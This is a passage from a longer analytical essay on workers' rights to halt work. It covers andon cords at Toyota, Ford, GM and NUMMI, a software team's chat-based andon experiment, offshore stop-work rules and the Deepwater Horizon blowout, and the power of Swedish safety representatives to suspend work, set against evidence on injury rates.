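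Ford understood this at Dearborn, according to Liker's account in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2*. The company worked with former Toyota employees for a couple of years and created team leaders who would be free to answer pulls. Its finance department then pointed out that another plant built the same trucks without team leaders, and said it would abolish the role unless Dearborn's results justified the expense. The BBC blamed the cord's failure on generations of mistrust between workers and managers, which Liker accepts as only part of the explanation. He believes the team leaders would have made the cord work in time, though he admits he can't prove it.

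His account doesn't establish whether mistrust would have kept workers from pulling the cord even with a secure team leader beside them. It is also unclear what happened afterwards. Graban asked former Ford staff for Lean Blog's *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), but almost all of them had left between 2003 and 2008.

A General Motors plant in Detroit instead made up for stops by running its line faster. According to WardsAuto's *Getting It Right*, the manager set the conveyor to build 73 vehicles an hour against a target of 70, so that workers wouldn't worry about falling behind if they pulled the cord. That margin allows about 20 minutes of stoppage in an eight-hour shift, roughly three times what Georgetown used, but it required workers to do each job about two seconds faster.

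### The cord in a union plant

Toyota was unsure whether American workers would use the cord honestly. "We wondered if workers would pull it just to get a rest," NUMMI's second president, Kan Higashi, recalls in *Stability and Change at NUMMI* by Adler, Goldoftas and Levine (1997). The company had some reason to worry. General Motors had closed the Fremont plant in 1982, when more than a fifth of the workforce was often absent, and NUMMI rehired almost all the laid-off workers who applied. Among the first 1,200 employees, 99% of the production workers had worked at the old plant.

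These workers had learned not to stop the line. For *Cultural Transformation at NUMMI*, UCLA researchers spent four months working in the plant. One worker told them that under General Motors he had found a car with a missing bolt and called his supervisor. The supervisor asked whether he was going to buy the car and told him to move it along.

Within two years, NUMMI was producing the highest-quality cars of any American plant, with productivity almost twice the old plant's best. That would have been very difficult if workers had constantly faked problems to get a rest. They also had little to gain by faking, since pulling the cord usually brought a team leader over and gave the worker no rest. In the one exception, according to the union activists Parker and Slaughter (1989) in *Management's "Ideal" Concept*, a worker who spotted an unfinished job from an earlier station could pull the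 cord and get a breather while a colleague took the blame.

No one can say how much the cord contributed to NUMMI's success, because Toyota changed almost everything else as well. Production workers had more than 250 hours of training in their first six months, while typical American car workers rarely got even 40 in their first year. The contract promised no layoffs except in severe economic conditions. The workers also knew the risk of unemployment, since about 40% of those who lost their jobs at the old plant were still unemployed at the end of 1983.

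Pulling the cord could also get a worker into trouble. The board showed everyone which station was behind, and NUMMI's rules allowed managers to discipline and even fire people who failed to keep up. Parker and Slaughter describe a woman at a Mazda plant who pulled the cord several times in one day. The next day, managers came to watch her and set up a video camera. She fell further and further behind without pulling the cord, then stepped off the end of a platform and injured her ankle. The managers blamed her for not using the cord. This is one story from committed critics of the system, but it fits the theory that fear of reprisal causes missed stops. However, in anonymous surveys at NUMMI, about 90% of workers said they were satisfied with their jobs.

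Some stops at NUMMI also failed because managers overrode them. Adler found that group leaders, the lowest level of management, sometimes pulled the cord again immediately to keep the line going and left the underlying problem for later.

NUMMI's injury record was no better than average. Adler and colleagues found that the plant mostly recorded between 30 and 45 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers a year from 1988 to 1992, compared with an average of 35.2 for car plants of its size in 1992. NUMMI probably reported its cases more fully than most plants, but its recorded rate did not improve while the quality of its cars kept rising.

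Then, in August 1992, it began building a new model whose parts often didn't fit, so workers pushed and wrenched them into place. The following month, 12% more workers missed work because of job-related injuries and illnesses than a year earlier. The cord suits a fault that a worker can point to and a leader can fix in a minute, but repetitive strain builds up over thousands of jobs, none of which looks like an emergency.

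The union and NUMMI both took safety measures that did not involve the cord. In its first contract, the union had given up the right to strike over health and safety, so it called in the state safety regulator, which issued two citations for serious violations in January 1993. Before launching a new truck in 1995, NUMMI trained the planning team in ergonomics and rotated workers between jobs from the first vehicle. The truck area had nearly 30% fewer injuries in the first three months than a year earlier.

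### When team leaders fill empty stations

As injuries mounted during the 1992 launch, more workers stayed at home, and team leaders, who were meant to help workers, had to fill in for them on the line. That left nobody to cover for workers while they learned a second job. Unable to switch jobs, workers kept straining the same muscles, and more of them got hurt.

An employee of Hino Motors, a truck maker that Toyota then controlled, described a similar shortage in 2019. In an anonymous review quoted in Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message*, the employee wrote that the plant in Williamstown, West Virginia, was often scrambling to cover positions, and that team leaders were normally working at a station and not really available to lead their teams or step in. The review is one person's view of one plant and gives no count of unanswered calls, but it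 suggests that even a company in Toyota's group could lack people free to respond.

An operator can make a stop right nearly useless by understaffing, without touching the cord. Suppose that any of four neighbouring team leaders can answer a pull and that each is busy on the line 40% of the time, as NUMMI intended. If they are busy independently of one another, all four are busy for about one pull in 39. If each is busy 90% of the time, nobody is free for about two pulls in three. Real shortages would be worse on bad days because absences cluster. At NUMMI, they were a particular problem on Mondays and Fridays.

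### A cord for programmers

*Andon Cords in Development Teams* (Ayers and Cohen, 2019) describes an experiment at Excella, an IT consultancy working for the US immigration service, and includes figures on pulls and speed. Ayers and Cohen's software team had noticed that programmers kept reporting tasks as "almost done" for days. From May 2018, anyone who was stuck could type "Andon" in the team's chat. This alerted everyone, switched on a flashing red light and inflated a dancing tube man, and the team stopped work to help.

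Early on, the team averaged 0.4 pulls a day, or two a week, the same number Schifferes reported for the entire Ford plant. The team also measured cycle time, the number of days a task spent in progress.

| Period | Pulls | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|
| First three weeks | Frequent | About 3 days |
| About two months in | None | About 11 days |
| After the team changed the rules | Frequent again | About 2 days |

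The figures fit the idea that calling for help early saves time, but they can't establish it, because there was no comparison team and the work changed during the project. When pulls stopped again around the new year, the team was moving offices during the holiday season, which could have slowed the work by itself. The team also began pulling the cord for matters unrelated to programming and later rewarded pulls with toy money, so pulls in the autumn aren't directly comparable to those in May. Ayers said quality hadn't fallen, but that it would have been hard to measure.

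The team's explanation for the silence in July is more useful than the correlation. Some programmers hadn't wanted to admit they were stuck on a task everyone thought was easy. Others had seen their colleagues concentrating and didn't want to interrupt. The programmers ate lunch together and had chosen the cord themselves, and nobody had threatened them.

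## Interviews, surveys and accident reports: stop-work authority

Embarrassment kept Excella's programmers from pulling a cord they had chosen themselves. A worker on an oil rig may also risk her job by calling a halt, even when her life may be at risk if she stays silent. Many companies in dangerous industries have therefore adopted stop-work authority, a written policy that lets anyone on site halt unsafe work without asking a manager. The policy doesn't provide a cord, signal board or team leader, so the worker has to tell her colleagues to stop, and they have to listen.

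### The law offshore

Since June 2014, a federal rule (30 CFR 250.1930) has required American offshore operators to adopt a stop-work policy. They must give all personnel "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work when there is an imminent danger of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental damage. Anyone told to stop must do so at once, and the person in charge of the job must ensure that the work stops in an orderly and safe way.

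The regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), explained in the Federal Register (2013) that the stop authority covers only the specific task or activity that poses the danger. The group that holds this authority is also narrow. It includes contractors but not fishermen whose catch an oil spill would ruin, even though damage to the sea is one of the grounds for a stop.

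Work may resume once the person with "ultimate work authority", the one person in charge of the whole facility at that moment, decides that the danger has passed or never existed. The operator must record that decision in writing. During consultation, a commenter suggested that the supervisor of the task should order the restart instead. BSEE refused because the person with ultimate work authority is responsible for safety across the facility. The rule therefore doesn't leave the decision to the supervisor whose schedule the stop has disrupted, but it provides no independent adjudicator, since the operator still chooses who decides.

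Norway's *Working Environment Act*, published in English by the labour inspectorate Arbeidstilsynet, covers offshore petroleum work and makes it a duty for employees to interrupt work that they think endangers life or health. In Britain, the *Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* place the duty on employers, who must have procedures that let workers stop and get to safety. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, says its rules for managing offshore installations complement these regulations.

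| | What the law requires | When it applies | Who allows work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Operators must let everyone on site stop work | Imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm | The person with ultimate work authority |
| Norway | Employees must interrupt work | They consider that it endangers life or health | Nobody named, when an ordinary employee stops |
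| Britain | Employers must enable workers to stop and reach safety | Serious, imminent and unavoidable danger | Nobody named, but work may not normally resume while serious and imminent danger lasts |

The British version is closer to refusing work than to halting it. The American text may change, since BSEE (2025) put a further revision of its safety-management rules on its agenda in July 2025, but in August 2026 the stop-work section was still the 2013 version.

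### What holds people back

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that whether work stops depends on the circumstances as well as on the individual's willingness to stop it. Workers worried about others' reactions, not being believed and losing their jobs. They also disagreed about what was dangerous. Support from managers and colleagues made stopping easier, as did a written policy, which workers could give as their reason.

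Disagreement about danger is a different problem from fear of speaking up. A welder may put the chance of an explosion at one in a hundred while her supervisor, just as honestly, puts it at one in ten thousand. Teaching the welder to speak up would ensure the supervisor hears her estimate, but it wouldn't show who is right. For that they need a gas reading or a responder whose judgement they both trust.

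Another obstacle, reflected in the complaint in the paper's title, is that somebody will still have to do the job later if the crew stops. Focus groups may miss a good deal, because people asked about stopping for safety tend to recall the occasions that felt important.

### Crews that stopped all the time

For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), Havinga instead watched people at work, spending three months at a water utility and riding with six repair crews (ten operators in all). Some operators worked alone from a truck, fixing small leaks, while others worked in pairs with an excavator, digging up burst mains. They dealt with traffic, sewage, water under pressure and sometimes asbestos.

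These crews often stopped jobs. Operators working alone handed over all or part of almost half the jobs that Havinga observed, and more than half of the days included at least one stopped job. The crew usually called the dispatch office, explained what the job needed and left it for another crew. The reasons were practical: another crew had better tools or more people, the shift was about to end, or the repair would have cut off many households' water around dinner time.

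One operator found that his job was inside a rail corridor, where the rules required a rail observer, so he called dispatch to ask for one. The requirement was on a safety checklist that he hadn't opened. It was the only checklist requirement Havinga saw lead to a stop. All but one of the crews said some items on their checklists were impossible to meet. If a crew had stopped over such an item, the next crew would have arrived with the same tools and faced the same problem.

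The operators didn't regard handing over a job as a safety decision, and new recruits learned when to do it as part of the trade. Nobody made operators justify handing over. They also knew of colleagues who had stopped because they were tired and had faced no bad consequences.

On this basis, Havinga and colleagues challenge the two usual remedies, assertiveness training and stop-work policies. Both are based on the idea that stopping work is hard and unusual, that workers need courage or permission to do it, and that the matter ends once work stops. They cite training programmes that began in airline cockpits. Some of these made people more willing to challenge a superior during exercises, but as Havinga and colleagues read the research, the programmes as a whole have not improved safety. They recommend giving crews another way to get the job done, such as a specialised team that takes over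 when the standard crew can't work safely.

The evidence supports this recommendation better than it supports the case against policies. Havinga and colleagues counted as a stop any case in which a crew decided not to finish a job at the assigned time with its usual members, or considered not doing so. This broad definition includes a good deal of ordinary rescheduling, which partly explains why stops were so common. Stopping was also easier because the utility had spare crews and a leak that only wet the grass could wait. When a job was urgent and no other crew was free, the operators carried on. They were also reluctant to leave an open hole in the road or a street without water.

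Work on an oil rig is more like those urgent cases, because another crew can seldom take over the well and a day's delay is expensive. A written policy may matter more there, as it did to the gas workers who wanted something to cite.

For the tenant with the mistaken notice, the study suggests a stop that passes her case to a leasing manager who can check the ledger and then send, correct or withdraw the notice. The landlord could accept that more easily than a plain halt, since he would still get any rent she owed.

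### Fear of reprisal

Australian Unions' *Beneath the surface* reports on an anonymous online survey that the Australian Council of Trade Unions and three other unions ran among members in offshore oil and gas in January and February 2025. Of the 501 people who completed it, 25% agreed that management pressed workers not to raise health and safety issues, compared with 16% in a 2023 survey of 3,043 Australian workers generally.

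The offshore sample was self-selected, and the unions that ran the survey wanted its results to support changes in offshore safety law. Members with a grievance were probably more likely to respond. The 2023 survey used an outside panel with quotas for age, gender and state, so the nine-point gap may partly reflect who answered. It may also reflect job insecurity more than anything particular to oil and gas, since 44% of the offshore respondents were casual workers. A company can stop calling a casual worker who makes trouble, without having to dismiss her. One man wrote that people don't report "because they will get moved on."

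The survey's most striking figure is also its weakest, because it comes from a question about sick leave that few offshore workers answered. The unions write that 72% of offshore respondents, compared with 42% of workers generally, worried that raising safety issues could harm their job security. Those percentages cover only people who had needed time off for a work-related injury or illness, hadn't taken it, and were asked why. By the survey's own percentages, that group included about 38 offshore workers, and some 27 of them said they had feared for their jobs. Even in a random sample, a group of 38 would give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

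The figures are still relevant, because a person who is afraid to take sick leave is probably at least as afraid to halt a rig. But the survey questions were about raising issues and taking leave, so the answers don't show how many people saw a danger, had the authority to stop the work and kept quiet.

American companies and other commenters had similarly told BSEE in 2011 that stop-work programmes had failed in past offshore accidents because people hesitated for fear of reprisal. They argued that the programmes should stay voluntary, but BSEE made them mandatory. The stop-work section of its rule does not itself provide a remedy for a worker whose employer punishes her for stopping work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged the protection against retaliation inadequate in *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

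Norwegian law gives more concrete protection to workers who report a danger. If an employee gives reason to believe that retaliation took place, the employer has to show that it didn't, and an employee who wins can claim compensation even if the employer was not at fault. The tenant in the earlier example, who expected to lose her lease if she stopped a notice, would need similar protection.

### Deepwater Horizon

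On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing work on the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and the contractor Halliburton had cemented the well. The well blew out at about 9:50 p.m. Eleven men died, and almost five million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days.

When the Macondo well blew out in April 2010, the companies involved already had stop-work policies, but no federal rule required them. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, BSEE's predecessor, reviewed these policies along with the companies' other practices in its investigation. Its *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) describes several moments when someone might have used stop-work authority.

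The clearest warning came during the negative test, in which a crew lowers the pressure in a well to see whether the cement will hold back oil and gas. The pressure in the drill pipe should have matched the pressure in another line to the well, but it didn't. The crew discussed the difference, ran a second test on the other line and attributed the first reading to a "bladder effect", a theory that later proved unfounded. After watching for 30 minutes without seeing any flow, they concluded at around 7:45 p.m. that the well had passed.

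In fact the cement had failed. Oil and gas began to enter the well, and the crew missed several more signs until 9:42 p.m., when drilling mud was already spraying onto the rig. People with the authority to stop the job had carried on with it for almost two hours.

According to BOEMRE, the crew carried on because they thought the well was safe. They had noticed and discussed an odd reading, but then accepted a shared explanation for it. After that their judgements were no longer independent, so a dozen more people on the rig floor who believed the same explanation would have added almost no further check.

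They also lacked information, and permission to stop work doesn't help people who have no reason to think anything is wrong. BP had decided to rely on a single cement barrier and had made other choices that added risk, but it did not explain the growing danger to Transocean. Several simultaneous operations also made the flow harder to detect.

Stopping work would not have been enough later in the evening either. Once gas is rising through a well, it keeps coming unless the crew acts to control it. The safest time to simply stop was right after the first test, when waiting would have caused little more than a delay.

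The case is poor evidence for the commenters' view that fear of reprisal is what defeats stop-work programmes, though BOEMRE's account doesn't rule out fear. Somebody may have doubted the theory and said nothing, and an investigator would have trouble finding out, since some of those present had died and others had reason to be careful about what they said.

### Knowing how the story ends

Hindsight bias is people's tendency, once they know an event happened, to see it as more predictable than it was. Accident reports are especially prone to it because investigators start from the explosion and work backwards through the records, looking for warning signs. BOEMRE writes that the pressure reading "should have alerted the rig crew to potential problems", a judgement that is easier to make once the cause of the reading is known.

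To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose crews run 1,000 such tests. Two wells have failed cement and give an odd reading, and another 40 give an odd reading for some harmless reason. The chance that an odd reading means failed cement is then about 5%, so a crew that says "it's probably nothing" is correct, although after a blowout the same reading looks like proof that the cement had failed.

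However, hindsight doesn't fully excuse the decision. If a day's delay costs $1 million and a blowout costs $1 billion, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a blowout is above 0.1%, by the same calculation as for the tenant's notice. Even if only one cement failure in ten led to a blowout, an odd reading would mean a risk of about 0.5%, five times that threshold. So the crew could have been wrong to continue even if they were right that the reading was probably harmless.

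Other failings were visible beforehand. On 8 March, six weeks before the disaster, oil or gas had entered the same well and the crew had taken about 30 minutes to notice. BP did not investigate why, though the need for an inquiry was already clear.

Accident reports have a separate weakness as evidence on stop rights because they select for missed stops that ended badly. If someone had halted the work at 7:45 p.m. and the crew had repaired the cement, the only record might have been a line in a drilling log and a complaint about the delay. Havinga and colleagues avoided both problems by recording decisions as crews made them, though they were unlikely to see a disaster in three months.

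### Whether a duty to stop shifts blame onto workers

If everyone has a duty to stop unsafe work, a company can ask each worker after an accident why she didn't. BSEE, for example, summarizes its rule as making "responsible any and all personnel who witness" a dangerous activity. Havinga and colleagues write that many companies have workers sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, and that such policies provide a way to hold workers accountable after an accident.

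There is little evidence that companies actually use stop-work authority to shift accountability onto workers. Havinga and colleagues cite a single article, from an Egyptian newspaper, about a fallen crane. In a second example, managers at a Mazda car plant blamed an injured woman for not pulling the andon cord. The Chemical Safety Board discussed the effect on workers' liability in its chapter on the weaknesses of the American rules, and insisted that ultimate responsibility stays with the employers and others who create or control the risk.

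After Deepwater Horizon, BOEMRE faulted the crew for misreading the test and missing the flow, but it held BP ultimately responsible for safe operations at the well. Official blame did not fall mainly on people who had failed to stop work. Operators also face the penalties for breaking the safety-management rules, including fines and disqualification. But Deepwater Horizon was one very public disaster, and a company may treat a less public accident, such as a broken wrist on a night shift, differently. To find out whether a duty to stop changes who is blamed, researchers would have to compare whom companies disciplined after similar accidents before and after adopting it.

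Even so, it is easy to avoid shifting blame onto people who hold stop authority. The British regulations require the employer to make stopping possible and do not expose the worker to blame. In Norway, elected safety representatives who halt work are not liable for the losses. A tenant should likewise have the right, but no duty, to stop a notice. Otherwise, the landlord could answer her claim for wrongful eviction by pointing out that she never used that right.

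### Injury rates

None of these studies or investigations isolates the effect of stop-work authority on injuries. Weber and colleagues asked what influences decisions to stop work, Havinga and colleagues observed how crews make those decisions, and the unions measured opinions and self-reported injuries at a single point in time. BSEE expected its rule to prevent accidents but wrote that the benefits were difficult to quantify.

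The American rule would be hard to evaluate even with perfect records. It applied to all offshore operators at once, so there is no similar group without the rule to compare them with. It also came with outside audits, new job safety analyses, a plan for employee participation and a hotline for reporting hazards. If injuries fell after 2014, any of these could have been the reason. Some companies also had stop-work policies before the rule.

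BSEE estimated that the whole package would cost about $17 million a year. It also cited an underground blowout in 1987 that cost $274 million. The package would therefore pay for itself if it prevented one accident of that size every 16 years, even without counting lives saved. That is a modest requirement, but these figures don't show whether the rule has met it, or how much of any benefit would come from stop-work authority.

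The injury counts may be unreliable. Australia's offshore regulator recorded 21 injuries in 2024 that kept someone off work for three days or more. In the unions' survey, 56 respondents said they had a work-related injury or illness in the previous year that required more than a week off. The slightly different periods and the survey's inclusion of psychological harm may explain part of the gap. But if fear also keeps injuries out of the records, a stop-work policy that made people less afraid could raise the official injury rate while making the work safer.

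## Workforce statistics: safety representatives who can halt work

American offshore operators all had to adopt stop-work policies at the same time, so no operators without such policies were left for comparison. Countries can be compared, because only some let one employee halt other people's work. Sweden gives this power to the safety representative, or *skyddsombud*, an employee who looks after colleagues' health and safety. The representative can stop a job even when the colleague doing it is too afraid to.

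Swedish workplaces with at least five regular employees must have one or more safety representatives, according to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's report to the government, *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024). The local union almost always appoints them, usually for three years. A few people in each workplace therefore hold the right to stop work on behalf of everyone else, which should limit false stops.

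### The Swedish procedure

To suspend work, the representative must believe that it poses an immediate and serious danger to someone's life or health. She tells the employer, in writing or aloud, that she is suspending the work and why, and keeps a written record. According to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, she can suspend an agency worker's work as well as an employee's.

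If the employer agrees that the work is dangerous, he removes the danger, preferably with the safety representative's help, and work resumes when she agrees that it is safe. They don't have to tell the Authority. If the employer disagrees, he calls the Authority, which normally inspects the workplace on the same or the following day but sometimes decides by telephone. It then either prohibits the work or lets it resume at once. Either side may appeal to an administrative court within three weeks. If there is a chief safety representative, that person appeals in place of the representative who stopped the work.

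Work stays stopped until the Authority decides, so an employer who thinks the stop is unjustified has good reason to call it quickly. The employer cannot overrule the representative, whereas a group leader at NUMMI could overrule a stop. The Swedish Authority belongs to neither side, unlike the person who decides on a restart on an American oil rig.

According to the Swedish trade union confederation LO, a safety representative can also stop work when someone is working alone and safety requires it, or when the employer is breaking an existing ban. An employer who obstructs a representative owes damages. Under the Government of Sweden's *Work Environment Act* (1977), representatives are not liable for losses caused by their stops.

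Students also have safety representatives, but the Authority says those representatives may not suspend work. A student in a school workshop can lose a finger as easily as an employee, so the law evidently doesn't give this power to everyone who faces the danger.

### What other countries allow

Most Australian states follow a model Work Health and Safety Act, and New Zealand has a similar law, the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015. Both let a safety representative direct colleagues to stop work, but only after she has completed training. She must also consult the employer first, unless the danger is too urgent.

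Under Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act, halting work normally requires two certified members of the workplace's safety committee to agree, one chosen by the workers and one by management. In the United States, the power to halt work comes from a contract between the United Mine Workers and coal companies, so it covers only the mines of companies that have signed.

| Place | Who can halt work | When | If the employer objects |
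|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | One representative | Immediate and serious danger | The Authority decides, normally after a visit the same or next day |
| Australia and New Zealand | One trained representative | Serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard, normally after consultation | Either side can ask the regulator for help |
| Ontario | A worker member and a management member together | A breach of the law creates a danger that cannot wait | Either member can call an inspector |
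| American coal mines under the union contract | The union's safety committee | The committee believes there is imminent danger | The employer must withdraw the miners first and argue afterwards |
| Britain | No representative | No general power | Representatives can investigate, inspect and complain |

Ontario's rule works like two-out-of-two voting among sensors, since two certified members must agree before work stops, but one of them represents the employer, which loses money from the stop. The law accounts for this by letting Ontario's labour board authorize a certified member to stop work alone where the joint procedure has failed to protect workers.

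Training should make a representative better at telling real hazards from harmless ones. But a newly elected Australian representative who hasn't yet taken the course can't order anyone out of a trench, even if she sees its wall bulging. Her colleagues can refuse to work in it, but each of them has to do so individually. Swedish representatives can halt work without waiting for training, though many of them may be inexperienced, since about 40% to 45% of the entries turned over each year when the Authority still kept a national register.

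### How often Swedish representatives stop work

Nobody knows how many stops there are in Sweden, because those that employers accept go unreported. The Swedish Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket) counts only the stops that employers ask it to review. It also counts cases in which a representative asks the employer to fix a problem, is dissatisfied with the answer and asks the Authority for a ruling. Work continues in the meantime, so this second power is a review trigger. The Authority's annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, gives figures for both.

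| Year | Disputed stops | Inspections that followed | Requests for a ruling | Inspections that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 62 | 606 | 367 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 | 485 | 322 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 | 523 | 338 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 | 424 | 375 |
| 2025 | 112 | 51 | 469 | 387 |

The 2021 total includes 30 stops linked to covid. Excluding pandemic cases, disputed stops rose from 73 in 2021 to 112 in 2025, with a dip in between. *Över 1 000 strider om skyddsombudsstopp*, in the newspaper Aktuellt i Politiken, reported in October 2026 that employers had asked the Authority to lift stops more than 1,000 times. At the recent average of 97 a year, that many requests would take about ten years to accumulate.

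The Authority estimates that Sweden has 95,977 safety representatives, a total it reached by adding up numbers from the three union confederations, mostly for 2023. The figure is an estimate because the register closed in 2008 and the total leaves out representatives whom employees elect without a union. Based on this estimate, employers disputed one stop for every 857 representatives in 2025.

The packing-plant example assumed that a worker makes a false stop once in 500 shifts. At that rate, Sweden's representatives would make about 42,000 false stops in a year of 220 shifts. Employers would have to accept almost all of them without calling the Authority, which is hard to believe. Representatives probably stop work far less readily than the imaginary packers. They also don't watch a conveyor all day, and the law requires more than a suspicion.

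Accepted stops might still far outnumber disputed ones. If employers accepted nine stops out of ten, there would have been 1,120 stops in 2025, or one for every 86 representatives. Even at that rate, stops would be far rarer than calls for help by andon cord at Toyota's Kentucky plant.

The annual report doesn't give the number of disputed stops that the Authority upheld, and no published national count seems to exist. Such a count could miss justified stops. The Authority writes that in many cases it gets the two sides to find a solution themselves, so it neither inspects nor rules. An employer may also repair a broken guard before the inspector arrives, leaving nothing to ban even though the stop was justified.

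### From machines to classrooms

Health and social care had the most disputed stops in 2025, with 36, followed by education with 19 and transport with 12. The most common grounds were threats and violence, and the indoor environment. A car plant can leave a press idle overnight, but care home residents still need dinner, and if staff withdraw from a violent patient, someone still has to look after him.

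A stop over workload is harder still to judge. The Local, a news site, reports that a safety representative suspended work at a Stockholm police unit where four officers were handling five large investigations with nearly 2,000 victims. The unit's head said the workload was very high and that he had never known such a stop in 40 years with the police. The unit later resumed work, though the problem had not been solved. The stop may have protected the officers, but it delayed the investigations, and the victims had no say in it.

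Inspectors cannot measure exhaustion the way they measure gas. In *Liv eller hälsa*, a bachelor's thesis at Lund University, Künstlicher (2019) compared the Authority's decisions on stops over stress, anxiety and lone work. She found very little earlier research and no uniform definition of the psychosocial work environment. She thinks this can make it hard for an outside official to judge consistently whether a stop was lawful and how urgent the danger was.

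Adjudication can be quick only if someone can answer the disputed question in a day. The tenant's dispute would be easier in this respect, since an adjudicator can compare a rent receipt with a ledger.

### Halting work compared with asking for a ruling

In her 2004 thesis, *Skyddsombud i allas intresse*, the Swedish legal scholar Maria Steinberg compared 200 cases in which safety representatives had suspended work with 200 in which they had asked the authorities for a ruling. She analysed about 6,000 factors in all. Representatives influenced the employer or the authorities in 96% of the stops and 92% of the requests.

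The gap of four percentage points is small. Even if the two powers worked equally well, a gap that large would appear by chance in about one in eleven random samples of this size. Steinberg judged requests the more effective power in terms of influence, so she evidently did not rely on the percentages alone.

Her result suggests that a review trigger can achieve much of what a stop right does, at least where an authority takes requests seriously. In 2025 the Authority recorded 387 inspections for 469 requests, a higher ratio than for disputed stops. But the two sets of cases probably differed in urgency. A representative who sees a worker under an unsupported trench wall will stop the job, while one who worries about ventilation can wait for an answer. Requests might therefore work well for ventilation problems and still be useless when a worker is in immediate danger.

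Steinberg also drew both samples from cases that the authorities had registered, which leaves out stops that employers accepted at once. Evidence that stops influenced employers does not show that they made work safer. An employer may install a guard because of a stop without anyone knowing whether the guard prevented an injury.

Chief and regional representatives made most of the stops and requests in her sample. The country has about 1,500 regional representatives, who cover workplaces without a local one (Daver, 2026, *IF Metall backar om portade skyddsombud*). So most of the 96,000 people who hold the power to halt work may hardly ever use it.

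Fear could be part of the reason. In focus groups that the Authority commissioned, participants from LO's unions said that fear of falling out with managers and colleagues made it harder to recruit representatives, and that people in insecure jobs might see the role as a threat to their employment. Norstedts Juridik, a law publisher, reports that Steinberg has come across managers who talk of war when somebody points out defects. Regional representatives may have less to fear because they can go back to their union office afterwards. However, chief and regional representatives also have more experience, and colleagues may pass the difficult cases to them.

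### Representatives and injury rates

The best-known statistical study of injuries comes from Britain, where safety representatives cannot halt work. *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995) used a 1990 national survey to compare manufacturing plants with different safety arrangements. After adjusting for other differences recorded in the survey, it found that plants with a joint committee whose employee members were all union appointees had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than plants where managers alone decided on safety.

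In a plant with 500 workers, that would mean about three fewer injuries a year. Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2007) reanalysed the same survey in *Trade Unions, Institutional Mediation and Industrial Safety* and also found an advantage for committees on which unions chose at least some members. This makes it less likely that the result came from one choice of statistical method, but both analyses rely on one survey from a single year.

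Other British data suggest the opposite. Using the 1998 survey, Fenn and Ashby (2004) found in *Workplace Risk, Establishment Size and Union Density* that workplaces with a higher share of union members reported more injuries and illnesses.

Two kinds of selection could produce such conflicting results. People in dangerous jobs have more reason to join a union, so unionised workplaces may have more injuries because the work is more dangerous, which makes unions look harmful. Managers who care about safety may also be more willing to share decisions with a committee, and committees then look helpful even though these plants would have been safer anyway. A regression can adjust for a plant's size or industry, but surveys seldom record how dangerous the work was before the union arrived or how much the manager cared about safety.

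Unions may also raise the official injury rate by helping frightened workers report minor injuries. Suppose a mine without a union has 100 minor injuries and 10 serious ones. It records half of the minor injuries and all the serious ones, for a total of 60. A similar mine with a union has 90 minor injuries and 8 serious ones, and it records 80% of the minor injuries and all the serious ones, for a total of 80. The union mine has 11% fewer injuries, but its official count is a third higher.

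Alison Morantz's *Coal Mine Safety* (2013) compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. She put most weight on deaths and on traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, because companies can hardly hide them. Unionisation was associated with 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths. It was also associated with more injuries in total and more non-traumatic injuries, which she took as a sign that union and non-union mines report injuries differently.

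Her study fits the question best, because the union contract includes a real stop right. The range is wide, so the size of the effect on deaths is very uncertain, but even the low end would be a worthwhile improvement. Yet earlier research found no evidence that unions had made coal mines safer in the 1970s and 1980s, when their safety committees already had the contractual power to get miners withdrawn from a dangerous area. The stop right alone therefore cannot explain why the later figures are better. Mines, unions and the quality of the data may all have changed in between.

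The largest survey covers Europe. Walters, Wadsworth and Marsh (2012), in *Worker Representation and Consultation on Health and Safety*, analysed interviews with more than 28,000 managers in 31 countries. Workplaces with employee representation were more likely to have a safety policy and to manage risks actively, especially where managers were committed to safety. The survey measured what managers said they did and didn't count injuries. Managers in workplaces with representatives may also answer differently because they are more careful about what they claim or better informed.

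David Walters and Theo Nichols reviewed this literature and added case studies in *Worker Representation and Workplace Health and Safety* (2007). They concluded that representation generally improves safety but depends on support from the law, from managers and from unions outside the workplace. A tenants' representative without money, training or access to the landlord's records would have none of that support.

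### Separating the stop right from everything else

None of these regressions separates the effect of the power to halt work from the effect of representation in general. Union mines differ from non-union mines in their safety committees, grievance procedures, training and protection against dismissal, as well as in the right to stop work, and any of these could explain a fall in deaths.

The British results suggest that some of the benefit may not require a stop right. If union-appointed committees did prevent 5.7 injuries per 1,000 employees, they did it by inspecting, complaining and negotiating. A stop right might have prevented more injuries. Employers might also take complaints more seriously when they know a stop could follow, an effect that a count of stops would not measure.

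Comparing injury rates in Sweden and Britain wouldn't settle whether letting safety representatives halt work reduces injuries, because the two countries also differ in their industries, how they count injuries and much of the rest of their safety law. Comparing New Zealand's rates before and after its 2015 Act would have a similar problem, because the Act gave representatives the power to direct a halt but also changed the duties of companies and their directors.

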